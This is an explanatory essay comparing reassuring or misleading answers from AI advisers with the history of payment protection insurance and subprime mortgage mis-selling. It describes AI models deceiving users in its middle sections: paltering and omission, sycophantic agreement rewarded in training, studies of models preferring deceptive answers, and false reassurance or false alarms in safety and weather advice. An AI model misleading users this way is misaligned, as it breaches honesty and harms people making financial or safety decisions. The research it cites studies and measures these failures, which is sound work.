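# Reassuring language from AI advisers and the lessons of financial mis-selling

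## Reassurance, risk and mis-selling explained

Reassuring framing is wording, emphasis or omission that makes a risk seem smaller or more settled than the evidence supports. It is an old problem in retail finance, and regulators write rules against it. It is now a problem with AI models too, because people ask chat assistants whether a loan or investment is safe, or whether a symptom is harmless, and often get a confident, comforting reply. Much of the evidence on how such language harms people who act on it comes from the history of financial selling.

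### One question, two answers

A borrower on a fixed-term contract, with a history of back trouble, might ask an AI model whether to take the insurance offered with a loan. This insurance, called payment protection insurance (PPI), covers the repayments if the borrower cannot work. *What you need to know about payment protection insurance*, a guide from Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, lists people who may be unable to claim, including contract workers who lose their job, people who knew of an existing medical condition, and people off work with backache or stress.

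An invented but typical answer might be: "Yes, you'll be protected. The policy covers your repayments if illness, an accident or unemployment stops you working. It costs far less each month than the repayment you'd otherwise have to find. Borrowing is stressful, and it makes complete sense to want some security."

A plain answer might be: "Probably not, because policies like this often refuse claims from contract workers whose job ends, and claims for back pain or a condition you already knew about. Those are the most likely reasons you'd be out of work. I'd check for both exclusions before deciding. If neither appears, the cover may be worth its price."

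Both answers describe the same policy, and most of the reassuring one is true. But it describes the cover as it would work for somebody with a permanent job and no back trouble. The plain answer starts with the obstacle most likely to matter to this borrower and includes a check that would settle the question.

A fuller plain answer would also cover value. In 2019 ASIC, the Australian financial regulator, reviewed loan insurance from 11 banks and other lenders and found that customers got back 19 cents in claims for every dollar of premium. Some such cover pays out more. *Cash plans continue to rank top for FCA general insurance value* (Simons, 2026) reports from the UK regulator's figures that insurers paid out 39% of mortgage payment protection premiums in 2025, against 59% for motor insurance. A low payout is a reason to check the exclusions carefully, but it doesn't settle whether a particular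 person should buy the cover, because insurance normally returns less than it costs on average and a buyer without savings may still want it.

### The forms reassurance takes

"You'll be protected" is overconfident because it presents as certain something that depends on the small print. The standard for judging such claims is calibration, which is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. An adviser who says "I'm 90% sure" a hundred times should be right about ninety times.

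The sentence about illness, accidents and unemployment is accurate but misleading, because the borrower will take it as a description of their own cover. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering, "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression", and distinguishes it from lying and from passively omitting relevant information. Calibration is a weak defence against paltering because every sentence in a misleading answer may deserve full confidence.

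The answer also omits the exclusions and gives no hint that the borrower may be free to refuse. *How do I compare car loan offers?*, from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, tells borrowers who are told an add-on is compulsory to ask where the contract says so.

Comparing the premium with the monthly repayment makes the premium look small. The useful comparison is with what the insurer would probably pay this borrower, and by that measure the premium may be large. The closing remark about stress contains no information about the policy. Comforting someone is harmless by itself and often kind, but after three sentences of good news it can make the borrower stop worrying before they have found a reason to.

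*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts the misleading output of language models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. The paper examines 50 benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare models. All 50 test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. A model could therefore do well on most published tests of truthfulness and still give the reassuring answer about the loan insurance.

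### Why clients cannot check the advice

Advice is harder to judge than a kettle, which most shoppers can assess soon after buying it. Economists class advice as a credence good, a category that Darby and Karni introduced in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods as goods and services where the expert knows more about what the consumer needs than the consumer does. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the car runs and the owner notices nothing wrong.

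Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative was. We would expect this gap if some operations were unnecessary and only insiders could tell, but it doesn't prove that surgery was needless, because doctors' families may differ from other people in health and habits.

Because outcomes depend partly on chance, people often can't tell from what happens to them whether advice about risk was good. Suppose a hundred people follow bad advice and each takes a 12% risk of a serious loss. About 88 of them lose nothing and have no reason to doubt the advice, while the other 12 may blame bad luck. Similarly, a borrower who buys payment protection insurance (PPI) and never claims will not learn whether the insurer would have paid.

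### Mis-selling, and selling without a motive

Mis-selling means selling a financial product through misleading information or an unsuitable recommendation. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's financial regulator until 2013, called it "a failure to deliver fair outcomes for consumers", and the National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending, uses that wording in its report *Financial services mis-selling* (2016). Firms paid £22.2 billion in compensation for mis-selling payment protection insurance (PPI) between April 2011 and November 2015.

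Unsuitable advice and misleading emphasis can each break the rules on their own. Suitability requires that advice fit the client's circumstances, aims and capacity for loss. A policy on which a contract worker cannot claim fails that requirement even if the seller reads every clause aloud. The National Audit Office report illustrates misleading emphasis with a promotional tweet that overstates a product's benefits, printed beside a compliant version that fits a prominent warning into the same character limit. The auditors thought consumers were especially exposed in finance because the products are complex and their benefits may be uncertain.

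The FSA's definition does not require an intention to deceive, so it can be applied to AI models. But the comparison with a salesperson is limited, because a model may mislead people with nothing to gain, while firms and their sales staff had strong financial incentives to sell PPI, even to customers it did not suit.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence for a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The user reads the same words whatever the cause. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. Its training may have rewarded agreement over accuracy, so that it agrees with what the user seems to believe. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief helps it meet.

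Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the point with a program that uses one coin flip to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time the program trades and denies it, but the denial is not chosen for its effect on anybody. The example does not show that real models lack strategy. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov also found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. The origin of the strategy remains an open question, since it may have come from training or the prompt.

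The remedy depends on why the adviser reassures. A firm can cut the bonus that motivates a salesperson, while Shi and colleagues expect better training signals and calibration to help with a model that reassures out of habit. A model's reassurance can also serve the interests of its operator, the business that deploys it and gives it standing instructions. The operator may earn commission on the policy, which creates a conflict of interest because the adviser, or whoever deploys it, gains from a choice that may be worse for the client.

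*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), a study of language models as experts in credence-goods markets, concludes that consumers should expect overcharging even from a model with the benevolent objective of visibly maximising the combined payoff of expert and consumer. Overcharging only moves money from one to the other, so it leaves the total unchanged. Consumers need not fear too little treatment from such a model, because that would lower the total.

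### The threshold model

Reassuring language does financial harm when it changes a decision. A person accepts a risk if the perceived probability of a loss, multiplied by its size, is less than the benefit. If a borrower can save £100 by choosing a loan with a possible £2,000 charge, the loan is worth taking only if the chance of the charge is below 5% (100 / 2,000).

If the true risk is 12%, the expected charge is £240 and the loan loses £140 on average. If the true risk is 2%, the expected charge is £40 and the loan gains £60.

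| True risk | Risk as the borrower sees it | Decision | Expected cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | Goes ahead | £140 |
| 12% | 8% | Declines | None |
| 2% | 8% | Declines | £60 |
| 2% | 0.5% | Goes ahead | None |

An adviser who reports a 12% risk as 2% gives false reassurance, which means telling someone that a risk is acceptable when it is not. Reporting a 2% risk as 8% raises a false alarm, because the borrower is told that an acceptable risk is unacceptable. Both errors are harmful. In the other two rows, the adviser's number is wrong but the borrower still decides correctly, because the error does not cross the threshold.

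On these figures, too much warning also loses money. One false reassurance costs £140, as much as two and a third false alarms, so a warning that prevents one false reassurance but causes three false alarms saves £140 at a cost of £180.

Doctors have reasoned this way since Pauker and Kassirer published their threshold model in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula as P = 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is right when the probability of disease exceeds P. In the loan example, turning the offer down is the treatment. If the charge is coming, refusal saves £2,000 and gives up £100, so B is £1,900. If it is not coming, refusal costs £100, so H is £100. P is therefore 1 / (1 + 19), again 5%.

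Thresholds for action vary widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Thresholds also differ between people. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In the loan example, a borrower without savings might weigh a £2,000 charge twice as heavily as a richer borrower would, which halves the threshold to 2.5%. If the true risk is 4%, "that's an acceptable risk" is correct for the richer borrower but false reassurance for the poorer one. An adviser who knows the odds but nothing about the client cannot tell whether the reassurance is correct.

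The model describes behaviour only roughly. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that people often violate expected utility theory, on which the model is based, and the sums above leave out anxiety and lost trust. The model is useful because it puts both mistakes on one scale.

### When reassurance is right

If the true risk is 2%, the adviser who says "go ahead" is correct, and a worried borrower who listens is £60 better off on average. A policy of constant warning would lose this benefit of accurate reassurance.

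Medicine has studied reassurance more closely than finance has. According to *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions*, evidence was extremely scarce until 2008, when Linton and colleagues defined reassurance as a set of behaviours practitioners use to try to reduce patients' worries. Later work separated generic reassurance, or general comfort, from cognitive reassurance, which includes teaching patients about their condition and how to manage it.

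Comfort alone appears to do some good. *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* found that patients who perceived more generic reassurance from their doctor felt better able to cope afterwards and reported slightly less pain at three months, though no less disability. Doctors may have given more comfort to patients who were going to recover anyway, though the researchers thought this could explain only part of the result. A wider review, *The Impact of Reassurance on Musculoskeletal (MSK) Pain*, found both good and bad effects and rated the evidence for the good ones as stronger.

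### Both errors in one AI adviser

AI models give both unwarranted reassurance and unnecessary warnings. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy, safety and security advice, one model told a user hiding from an abuser to wear a disguise to a shop, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Models also urged apparently calm users to be "hyper-vigilant", which contradicts established practice for supporting people after trauma.

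*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) counted the two errors in a single assistant, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test replayed 69 cases in which the US National Weather Service had an alert in force and 32 in which it had none. When the assistant could not see the alerts, 26 of its 69 answers in the alert cases (37.7%) gave false reassurance, defined narrowly as implying that there was no hazard. The assistant described calm or unremarkable conditions, or reported no immediate threat, but never said outright that no alert existed.

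On the quiet days the same blind assistant reported some danger in 31 of 32 cases, so its false reassurance on dangerous days was not offset by restraint on safe ones. Access to the alerts cut false reassurance to zero but left false alarms in 28 of 32 cases (87.5%), all but one at the mildest level, "minor". The assistant's full production instructions brought both errors to zero. When Fadurudeen added only one sentence from those instructions, which told the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency, false alarms fell from 28 to 10. Telling the blind assistant to admit that it could not see alerts did not reduce false reassurance, which occurred in 31 of 69 cases, compared with 26 without that instruction. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

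This is a pilot, and the production version's false reassurance rate of zero should be read with some caution. Fadurudeen built the assistant, was the only person to label the answers on the alert cases, and wrote the final categories after a first pass had given that version a rate of 9.1%. These weaknesses are less likely to explain the large gap between the assistant with alert data and the one without, because both were given the same cases and the same neutral instructions.

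## How payment protection insurance was sold

British lenders and brokers sold around 45 million PPI policies between 1990 and 2010, for £44 billion in premiums, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Redress for payment protection insurance (PPI) mis-sales* (2014). Customers could seldom judge what sellers told them. Some sellers recorded their calls, so the regulator could compare what staff said with what the policy covered.

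### What the policies covered and what they cost

Lenders sold PPI with loans, cards and mortgages. Many policies covered death as well as accident, illness and redundancy. Payments for unemployment usually stopped after twelve months.

The exclusions applied to several of the most common reasons for losing an income. *Protection racket*, a report for the advice charity Citizens Advice (Tutton and Hopwood Road, 2005), compared the exclusions with official statistics. Many policies refused or restricted claims for back problems, the leading cause of sickness absence. Some did the same for mental illness, which accounted for 39% of claims for state incapacity benefit. Self-employed people, who made up one in eight workers, could typically claim only if they wound up their business.

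Cover varied between policies. Of eight that Tutton and Hopwood Road compared, four did not exclude back problems, one excluded them, one paid out on them for a shorter period, and two required a scan or X-ray evidence. A customer needed the full policy document to be sure what was covered, but lenders usually did not supply it until the customer had signed.

Card customers paid for PPI monthly. On personal loans lenders typically charged a single premium, which means that they took the whole price at the start, added it to the loan and charged interest on it. Suppose the premium is £1,000, the loan runs for five years and the interest rate is 10% a year, or 0.833% a month. The monthly repayment on the premium alone is

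1,000 × 0.00833 / (1 − 1.00833^−60) = £21.25

and sixty of these come to about £1,275. The borrower sees only a somewhat larger instalment, and may well assume that the insurance is a monthly charge that stops when they cancel it.

Cancelling a policy early was expensive. An Alliance & Leicester customer who cancelled a three-year policy after two years got back about 12% of the premium, although a third of the term remained. On a £1,000 premium, that was about £120, compared with £333 for a proportional refund. Around 30% of the bank's policies ended early, often because customers refinanced their loans, sometimes with the bank itself.

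In nine loans that Citizens Advice bureaux documented, the premium ranged from 13% to 56% of the sum borrowed. Those borrowers had come for help, so their policies may have been worse than most.

### A sale, step by step

Lenders began their sales pitch in their advertising, and Tutton and Hopwood Road collected examples from lenders' websites in the summer of 2005. HSBC told card customers they could "rest assured" that their repayments would "be taken care of". Lloyds TSB described its loan cover as "valuable reassurance" available only to people who asked for it when they applied.

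MBNA, a card company, offered "peace of mind" for "just a few pence a day" and promised to cover monthly repayments. At its rate of 72p a month per £100 owed, insuring a £1,000 balance cost about 24p a day, or £86 a year. During a claim the policy paid 3% of the balance each month, enough to meet the minimum payment on many cards. Tutton and Hopwood Road calculated that a borrower who claimed for twelve months and kept paying the premium would still owe £988 of the original £1,000 on a card charging about 30% interest a year. The promise to cover repayments was true, but a borrower could easily think it meant the policy would pay off the debt.

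The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2008) to Alliance & Leicester gives the fullest account of what happened next. The bank sold about 211,000 policies by telephone in three years. The FSA reviewed 100 randomly chosen sales calls from 2007 and fined the bank £7 million.

The bank trained its advisers to sell "assumptively", which meant including PPI in the quotation as though the customer had already agreed to it. Advisers quoted the monthly repayment only with the insurance included. A customer who hears a single price has little reason to ask whether part of it is optional.

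Advisers then looked for a need that the insurance could meet. They asked customers whether they would want a family member to inherit their full estate, without explaining that the question related to insurance, and later used the answer to justify life cover. They often recommended this cover to people with no dependants.

Advisers pressed customers who resisted, and trainers' notes described a "pressure cooker effect". When a customer repeatedly refused full cover, which cost £1,765 on average, advisers offered life cover at £520, typically without ever explaining that the customer could decline both. When customers asked whether the loan depended on the insurance, some advisers ignored the question and other sellers gave a false answer. A man in Devon told his local bureau that he had accepted a £7,700 premium on a £14,575 loan because staff said the lender would otherwise have turned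 him down. Such pressure works differently from reassurance, since the Devon borrower may have known what the policy was worth and bought it anyway to get the credit.

Sellers did not mention most exclusions. In early 2006, Alliance & Leicester's sales script mentioned only one of the policy's eight exclusions, for pre-existing medical conditions, and implied that there were no others. Advisers did not have to explain what counted as a pre-existing condition, although this exclusion accounted for about half of the claims that the bank rejected in late 2007. A man in Staffordshire who bought PPI with a second-hand car learned that his asthma counted only when the insurer refused his claim.

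The paperwork came by post after the call. It included the price, a policy summary with the main exclusions, and a statement of the customer's "demands and needs". The customer ticked, signed and returned the agreement. The covering statement confirmed that the customer had accepted the adviser's recommendation, but did not suggest weighing the enclosed information before making that acceptance final.

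| What the FSA found at Alliance & Leicester | Calls out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Adviser failed to give clear, fair and non-misleading information | 79 |
| Adviser did not disclose the single premium | Half |
| Adviser never quoted for the loan without PPI | 42 |
| Adviser mentioned no exclusions, or misled the customer about them | 40 |
| Policy highly unlikely to suit the customer | 35 |
| Adviser recommended full cover to someone who already had some | 26 |

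One call could fall into several rows. With a random sample of 100, the true share of clearly unsuitable sales could be anywhere from about 26% to 45%. The FSA could judge suitability only from what the adviser had asked, which was often too little to support any recommendation. No tribunal tested the findings, because the bank agreed the facts and settled early, which reduced its fine from £10 million.

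### How typical the bank was

The FSA's wider reviews suggest that Alliance & Leicester was not unusual, at least among firms selling PPI with personal loans. In 2005 the regulator visited 45 firms. It also commissioned 52 "mystery shops", with researchers posing as customers, at 19 firms, according to Compliance Monitor's *The FSA's PPI Review*. MPA, a mortgage trade magazine, reported the results. Thirty of the 45 firms sold PPI with cards, unsecured loans, secured loans or subprime mortgages. Around half of these failed to take reasonable steps to stop people buying policies on which they could not claim. Most of those selling by telephone said too little about exclusions and relied on documents to explain the rest. Sales of monthly-premium cover with ordinary mortgages, however, generally followed the rules.

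The Financial Services Authority's *FSA publishes latest findings on PPI* (2007), which covered 150 firms, reported that the vast majority now made it clear that the insurance was optional, and that nearly all single-premium policies offered some refund on cancellation. Many firms still did not explain the price, the limits of the cover or why an adviser had recommended it. One likely reason is that a salesperson can say the insurance is optional without weakening the pitch, while clearly explaining the price and exclusions gives the customer reasons to refuse.

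Even in face-to-face sales, customers often weren't told important details about the cover. The Financial Services Authority's *FSA update on its review of the sale of PPI* (2008) described mystery shopping in branches that sold single-premium cover with personal loans. Very few staff told the customer that the premium would be added to the loan and attract interest, and only half of the customers said they had heard about the key exclusions.

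### What staff and lenders earned

Alliance & Leicester paid its advisers more for selling payment protection insurance (PPI) than for selling loans. In 2007 an adviser taking incoming calls earned the same bonus from one loan with full cover as from six loans without any. For most calls, the bank set a target of selling PPI 50% to 55% of the time, and it cut the bonus by a quarter for anyone who fell short. The average bonus was only about 13% of salary, though some advisers earned substantially more. The FSA objected that the bank rewarded insurance sales without controls to catch bad ones, though it did not object to such rewards in principle. Staff who monitored the calls scored advisers largely on sales technique and did not assess whether the recommendation suited the customer.

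The bank earned about £135 million net from the policies over the three years. That is roughly £640 per policy, or half of what the average customer paid. The fine was about 5% of the £135 million.

The Competition Commission, which then investigated markets for the UK government, found that PPI across the industry paid out 14% of premiums in claims, compared with 54% for home insurance, The Independent reported. An earlier inquiry by the Office of Fair Trading, the consumer and competition authority, had put the PPI figure at 19%, according to NS Insurance. If single-premium policies matched the 14% average, the borrower in the example above would pay £1,275 for cover worth about £140 in expected claims.

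The Competition Commission's *PPI Provisional Findings* (2008) explained why no rival undercut such a profitable product. Customers were shopping for a loan, many did not know that anyone else sold the insurance, and few compared prices. The Commission estimated that they overpaid by more than £1.4 billion a year. According to the calculation behind that estimate, quoted in Retail Banker International, the twelve largest distributors made a 490% return on equity in 2006.

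Much of the premium could go to commission. In *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2014, Susan Plevin had borrowed £34,000 and paid a PPI premium of £5,780. The lender and the broker kept 71.8% of that premium, about £4,150, and nobody told her how much they were taking. The court held that this silence made her relationship with the lender unfair under the Consumer Credit Act. It reasoned that any reasonable borrower who knew the figure would have questioned whether the insurance was worth buying. After the judgment, a borrower could seek redress for undisclosed commission even if the adviser had described the policy accurately.

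### From early warnings to £38 billion

Journalists spotted the problem long before a regulator supervised the sales. Ferran's *Regulatory Lessons from the Payment Protection Insurance Mis-selling Scandal in the UK* (2012) cites a 1987 article in The Times headed "On the Dole and Still Paying Up" and a 1989 article in The Guardian headed "Protection Racket". Citizens Advice also used "Protection Racket" as the title of its 2005 report.

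Sales peaked in 2004. When the FSA took over regulating insurance sales in January 2005, lenders had already sold about two-thirds of the policies. That year Citizens Advice made a "super-complaint", which allows a recognised consumer body to ask the authorities to examine a whole market. In November the FSA wrote to chief executives with the findings of its first review. Alliance & Leicester replied in December that its systems met the requirements, but it did not change its training adequately for another two years.

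The Office of Fair Trading studied the market and referred it to the Competition Commission in February 2007. In January 2009, the Competition Commission's *PPI — Final Report* announced measures including a ban on selling PPI alongside the loan. Within weeks, the industry agreed with the FSA to stop selling single-premium policies.

Fines had done little by then. The Financial Services Authority's *The assessment and redress of Payment Protection Insurance complaints* (2010) counted 24 enforcement actions and £12.6 million in fines, about three days' worth of the annual overcharge the Competition Commission had estimated. The Financial Conduct Authority, the FSA's successor, later accepted that the profits had been too large for warnings and fines to change what firms did.

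In August 2010 the FSA issued rules on how firms must judge complaints about past sales and compensate the people affected. The British Bankers' Association and a lender, Nemo Personal Finance, asked the High Court to strike down the rules. Mr Justice Ouseley rejected their case in April 2011, and they did not appeal.

The larger banks had put many complaints on hold during the case. To clear the backlog, they paid most complainants without examining the merits, and over 90% of complaints led to a payment. When they began assessing complaints individually in 2012, the share they upheld fell to about 60%. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the banks were rejecting too many, and under its pressure firms agreed to look again at 2.5 million cases.

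The FSA had expected its complaint rules to cost the industry £0.8 billion to £1.3 billion over five years. It put the cost of the wider package, which overlapped with those rules, at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. Firms paid £22.2 billion in under five years, about five times the sum of the two upper estimates. After the complaints deadline had passed, *FCA publishes final PPI complaints report* (Jones, 2020) reported final totals of 32.4 million complaints and over £38 billion in redress. That redress is not far below the £44 billion in premiums, but it normally included interest, so firms did not necessarily refund most of the premiums.

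### Whether speech outweighed paper

Customers of Alliance & Leicester received the price and the main exclusions in writing before the contract became binding. The Financial Services Authority doubted that this would necessarily correct what had gone wrong in the telephone sale. The documents could help only if customers read and understood them and noticed, unprompted, that they contradicted what the adviser had said. Customers who had already agreed to buy were likely to treat them as a formality.

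The bank's sales offer some evidence that the conversation changed decisions. Its advisers telephoned people who had applied for a loan online and declined PPI, and some then bought it. Some of these buyers may have reconsidered on their own, however, and the FSA did not publish a separate count of them. Across all telephone loans, about 41% of borrowers ended up with a policy, so the pitch failed more than half the time, although some of those without a policy were ineligible.

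Other sellers discouraged customers from reading the terms. When a man in Lincolnshire began reading the small print of a car finance agreement, the seller told him there was no need because all the clauses had already been explained to him. He and his wife had also been told that the policy covered them both. After he fell ill, he found out that it covered only the first person named, who was not him.

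These cases support the conclusion that sellers could not rely on later paperwork to correct a false impression they had given in person. They provide little evidence about how well a written warning works when a customer sees it in time, because the PPI documents arrived late, often in very small print, and as confirmations. Nobody compared them with a short, prominent statement of the exclusions shown before the sale.

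### Objections from the industry

Some buyers wanted the insurance and benefited from it. The insurance industry said insurers accepted 85% of claims, while a Citizens Advice survey of its debt clients found that 85% of claims failed. Both figures could be right, because the charity's clients are poorer and in worse health than average and seek its help when something has gone wrong. Neither figure includes people who never claimed because they knew an exclusion applied.

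Even critics of payment protection insurance thought borrowers needed cover. Citizens Advice wanted a standard policy with fewer exclusions and complained that only 37% of new mortgage borrowers were covered. Upheld complaints suggest that the worst problems were with single-premium policies. By 2014 the larger firms were upholding around 85% of complaints about these policies, but only about 50% of complaints about mortgage cover with monthly premiums. These are shares of complaints, so we cannot use them to work out what share of all sales was bad.

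According to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), firms also argued that it was judging old sales by a standard of fairness that had changed since 2005, and that it was using broad principles, such as treating customers fairly, to "back fill" gaps in the detailed rules of the time. The FSA answered that the principles had applied throughout, and that it had criticised pressure selling and unclear information about whether cover was optional in each of its 2005, 2006 and 2007 reports.

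The FSA had the stronger argument for sales after January 2005, because it had told firms what they were doing wrong while they were still doing it. The objection has more force for the earlier two-thirds of sales, when only the general law and a voluntary industry code applied. The FSA recognised this difference by treating some of its new provisions as guidance, not rules, for complaints about that period. But even in 2003, lenders should have known without specific rules that it was wrong to tell customers that optional insurance was compulsory.

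The last complaint concerned claims management companies, which pursue compensation in return for a share of it. They advertised heavily and brought about 80% of the PPI cases that reached the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between firms and customers. The National Audit Office estimated that they took between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the £22.2 billion, or roughly a fifth.

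They certainly raised the number of complaints, and some complainants had never held a policy. But when the complainant had held one, firms paid out in over 80% of cases. That rate overstates how often the sale was bad, because it includes the payments that banks made in 2011 without checking. The Ombudsman's decisions are a more independent test. It overturned the firm's decision in 56% of the appeals from customers in the second half of 2013, and in 88% two years earlier.

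Banks could have reduced the number of people who used claims companies. Citizens Advice's *The cost of redress* argues that the banks' slow and reluctant response created the opportunity for these companies. Of the people who had used one, 39% did not know they could have complained themselves.

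## How subprime mortgages were sold

Subprime mortgages went to people with weak credit records, who paid more interest than other borrowers. American sellers often said little about what the loan would cost after the first two years, much as British sellers of payment protection insurance said little about when a policy would not pay. Lenders made $791 billion of subprime loans in 2006 and 2007, as house prices stopped rising and began to fall.

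### A loan with two interest rates

Critics of subprime lending objected most to the "2/28", a 30-year loan with a fixed rate for two years and a floating rate for the other 28. The floating rate changed every six months (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012, *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*). It was typically a set margin, such as six percentage points, above LIBOR, a benchmark for what banks charged one another for loans. The switch from the fixed rate to the floating one is called the reset.

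Suppose a family borrows $200,000 at 7%. The monthly payment is

200,000 × (0.07/12) / (1 − (1 + 0.07/12)^−360) = $1,331

After two years they still owe about $195,790, because early payments go mostly on interest. If the rate then moves to 10%, the payment for the remaining 336 months is

195,790 × (0.10/12) / (1 − (1 + 0.10/12)^−336) = $1,739

That is $408 a month more, a rise of 31%.

### The promise of refinancing

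Borrowers who noticed the reset had good reason to worry about it. Foote and colleagues record an allegation by the lenders' critics that these borrowers were told not to worry, because house prices were rising and they could refinance, taking out a cheaper loan to pay off the old one. This assurance is harder to document than the Alliance & Leicester pitch, which the regulator could hear in recorded calls.

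For some years, the promise that borrowers could refinance was often true. Borrowers could often qualify for a cheaper loan after making twelve monthly payments in a row. Among borrowers with credit scores below 620, who typically had serious repayment problems in the past, more than 80% of those who borrowed before 2006 had either repaid their loans or avoided serious arrears two years later. A broker who promised refinancing in 2004 could probably name customers who had done it.

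The promise depended on the house being worth more than the debt. Say the family paid $200,000 for the house and put down no deposit. If prices rise 8% a year, the house is worth about $233,000 at the reset, and a new lender would have to lend only 84% of its value. If prices fall by 10% over the two years, the house is worth $180,000, nearly $16,000 less than the debt. Few lenders would refinance that, and selling the house would not clear the loan. A fall in prices also affects many borrowers at the same time, leaving the families who most need to refinance unable to do so.

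Refinancing could cost money even when it was possible. In *Advertising Expensive Mortgages*, Gurun, Matvos and Seru (2016) found that 77% of the 1.18 million adjustable-rate loans they studied from subprime lenders carried a penalty for early repayment.

### What a broker earned from a dearer loan

Many borrowers found their loan through a mortgage broker, who matched them with a lender and handled the application. The lender could pay the broker a yield-spread premium, a commission that grew with the interest rate the borrower accepted. *Diagnosing Consumer Confusion and Sub-Optimal Shopping Effort* (Woodward and Hall, 2012) reproduces a lender's price list from April 2000. On a $100,000 loan with 60 days to complete, the broker received $250 if the borrower took a rate of 8.25%, and $2,250 at 8.875%. The higher rate added about $44 to the monthly payment. After four years, the extra payments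 would total more than the additional $2,000 the broker received.

The premium had a legitimate use. A buyer short of cash could accept a higher rate and let the lender's payment cover the broker's fee. But a buyer who didn't know about the premium might accept the higher rate and still pay the broker in cash. In Woodward and Hall's example, a broker whose costs are $2,400 collects $1,800 in cash from the borrower and $2,300 from the lender. A borrower who understood the arrangement could insist on paying only $100 in cash.

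The law at the time required brokers to estimate their cash charges early on, but they did not have to reveal the premium until the closing, when the borrower signed for the loan. It then appeared on a form that Woodward and Hall call bewildering. As with PPI, customers received the information after they had in effect agreed.

Woodward and Hall examined 1,525 brokered loans from six weeks in 2001. Brokers received an average of $4,111 per loan, on loans averaging about $113,000. To estimate how much of this borrowers could have avoided, the economists assumed that each borrower had two brokers compete for the loan, and inferred the brokers' costs from the charges in the data. Given those costs, adding a third broker would have saved a typical borrower $981 on a $100,000 loan and $1,866 on a $200,000 loan. They thought it unlikely that people would knowingly give up so much to avoid talking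 to one more broker, but they could not rule out that borrowers hated haggling.

How borrowers paid their brokers suggests that they were confused. Those who paid 30% to 40% of the broker's charge in cash, and the rest through the interest rate, paid $1,444 more in total at the median than those who paid almost nothing in cash. Similar borrowers should have paid about the same total however they split the charge. Black borrowers paid $939 more at the median than white borrowers with similar loans, credit scores and neighbourhoods.

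None of these loans were subprime. They had fixed rates, and the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, insured them against default. This makes the evidence of overcharging clearer, because brokers could not justify a high fee by the risk of default, but it doesn't measure how much subprime borrowers overpaid. Chung (2024) cites later studies that link brokers to mis-selling, higher fees and riskier loans across the wider market. The University of Florida's *Home buyers are overpaying mortgage fees. Shopping around can help* (2025) reports that most American buyers still overpay.

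### What advertisements left out

Gurun and colleagues analysed 37,432 mortgage advertising campaigns in print and direct mail between 2002 and 2006. Only seven stated the reset rate. About a third of the campaigns showed two interest rates, but the second was usually the annual percentage rate, a summary of the loan's cost that did not show what borrowers would pay after the reset. One lender advertised a rate of 1% without mentioning that it was temporary. Davis reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned more than 200 advertisers and media outlets about such claims.

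Borrowers might have learned the reset rate elsewhere, so an advertisement that omitted it did not necessarily harm them. Gurun and colleagues therefore tested whether lenders that advertised more also charged more. They predicted each loan's reset rate from the borrower's credit score and the loan's size, initial interest rate, location and date, and treated anything above the prediction as an overcharge. Lenders that advertised heavily charged higher reset rates than local rivals for similar loans. Riskier customers are unlikely to explain the difference, because people who borrowed from the advertisers defaulted less than otherwise similar borrowers.

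The economists also used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website. Its arrival in a city led lenders to cut their paid advertising, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of local borrowers. Even when the economists used only these changes, more advertising went with more expensive loans. They estimated that advertising raised the average advertiser's reset rate by 1.81 percentage points. On a $200,000 loan, that comes to $3,620 a year, or about $3,000 in present value for a borrower who pays the higher rate for one year and then refinances. Their upper bound, for a borrower who never stops paying the higher rate, is about $25,000.

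This is good evidence that the advertising steered people to worse loans. The dollar figures are less certain because they come from places where Craigslist changed lenders' behaviour, and they may not hold elsewhere.

### What borrowers knew about their loans

Borrowers tended to know the terms that set their current payment better than those that governed future increases. Bucks and Pence (2006), in *Do Homeowners Know Their House Values and Mortgage Terms?*, compared homeowners' answers in a 2001 Federal Reserve survey with lenders' records. The answers closely matched the records on monthly payments and on whether rates were fixed or adjustable, but not on the caps that limit how far an adjustable rate can rise. Among borrowers with adjustable-rate loans, 57% put the lifetime cap at less than five percentage points, but only 6% of loans in the lenders' data had a cap that low. When asked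 the most their rate could rise at each adjustment, 35% answered "don't know".

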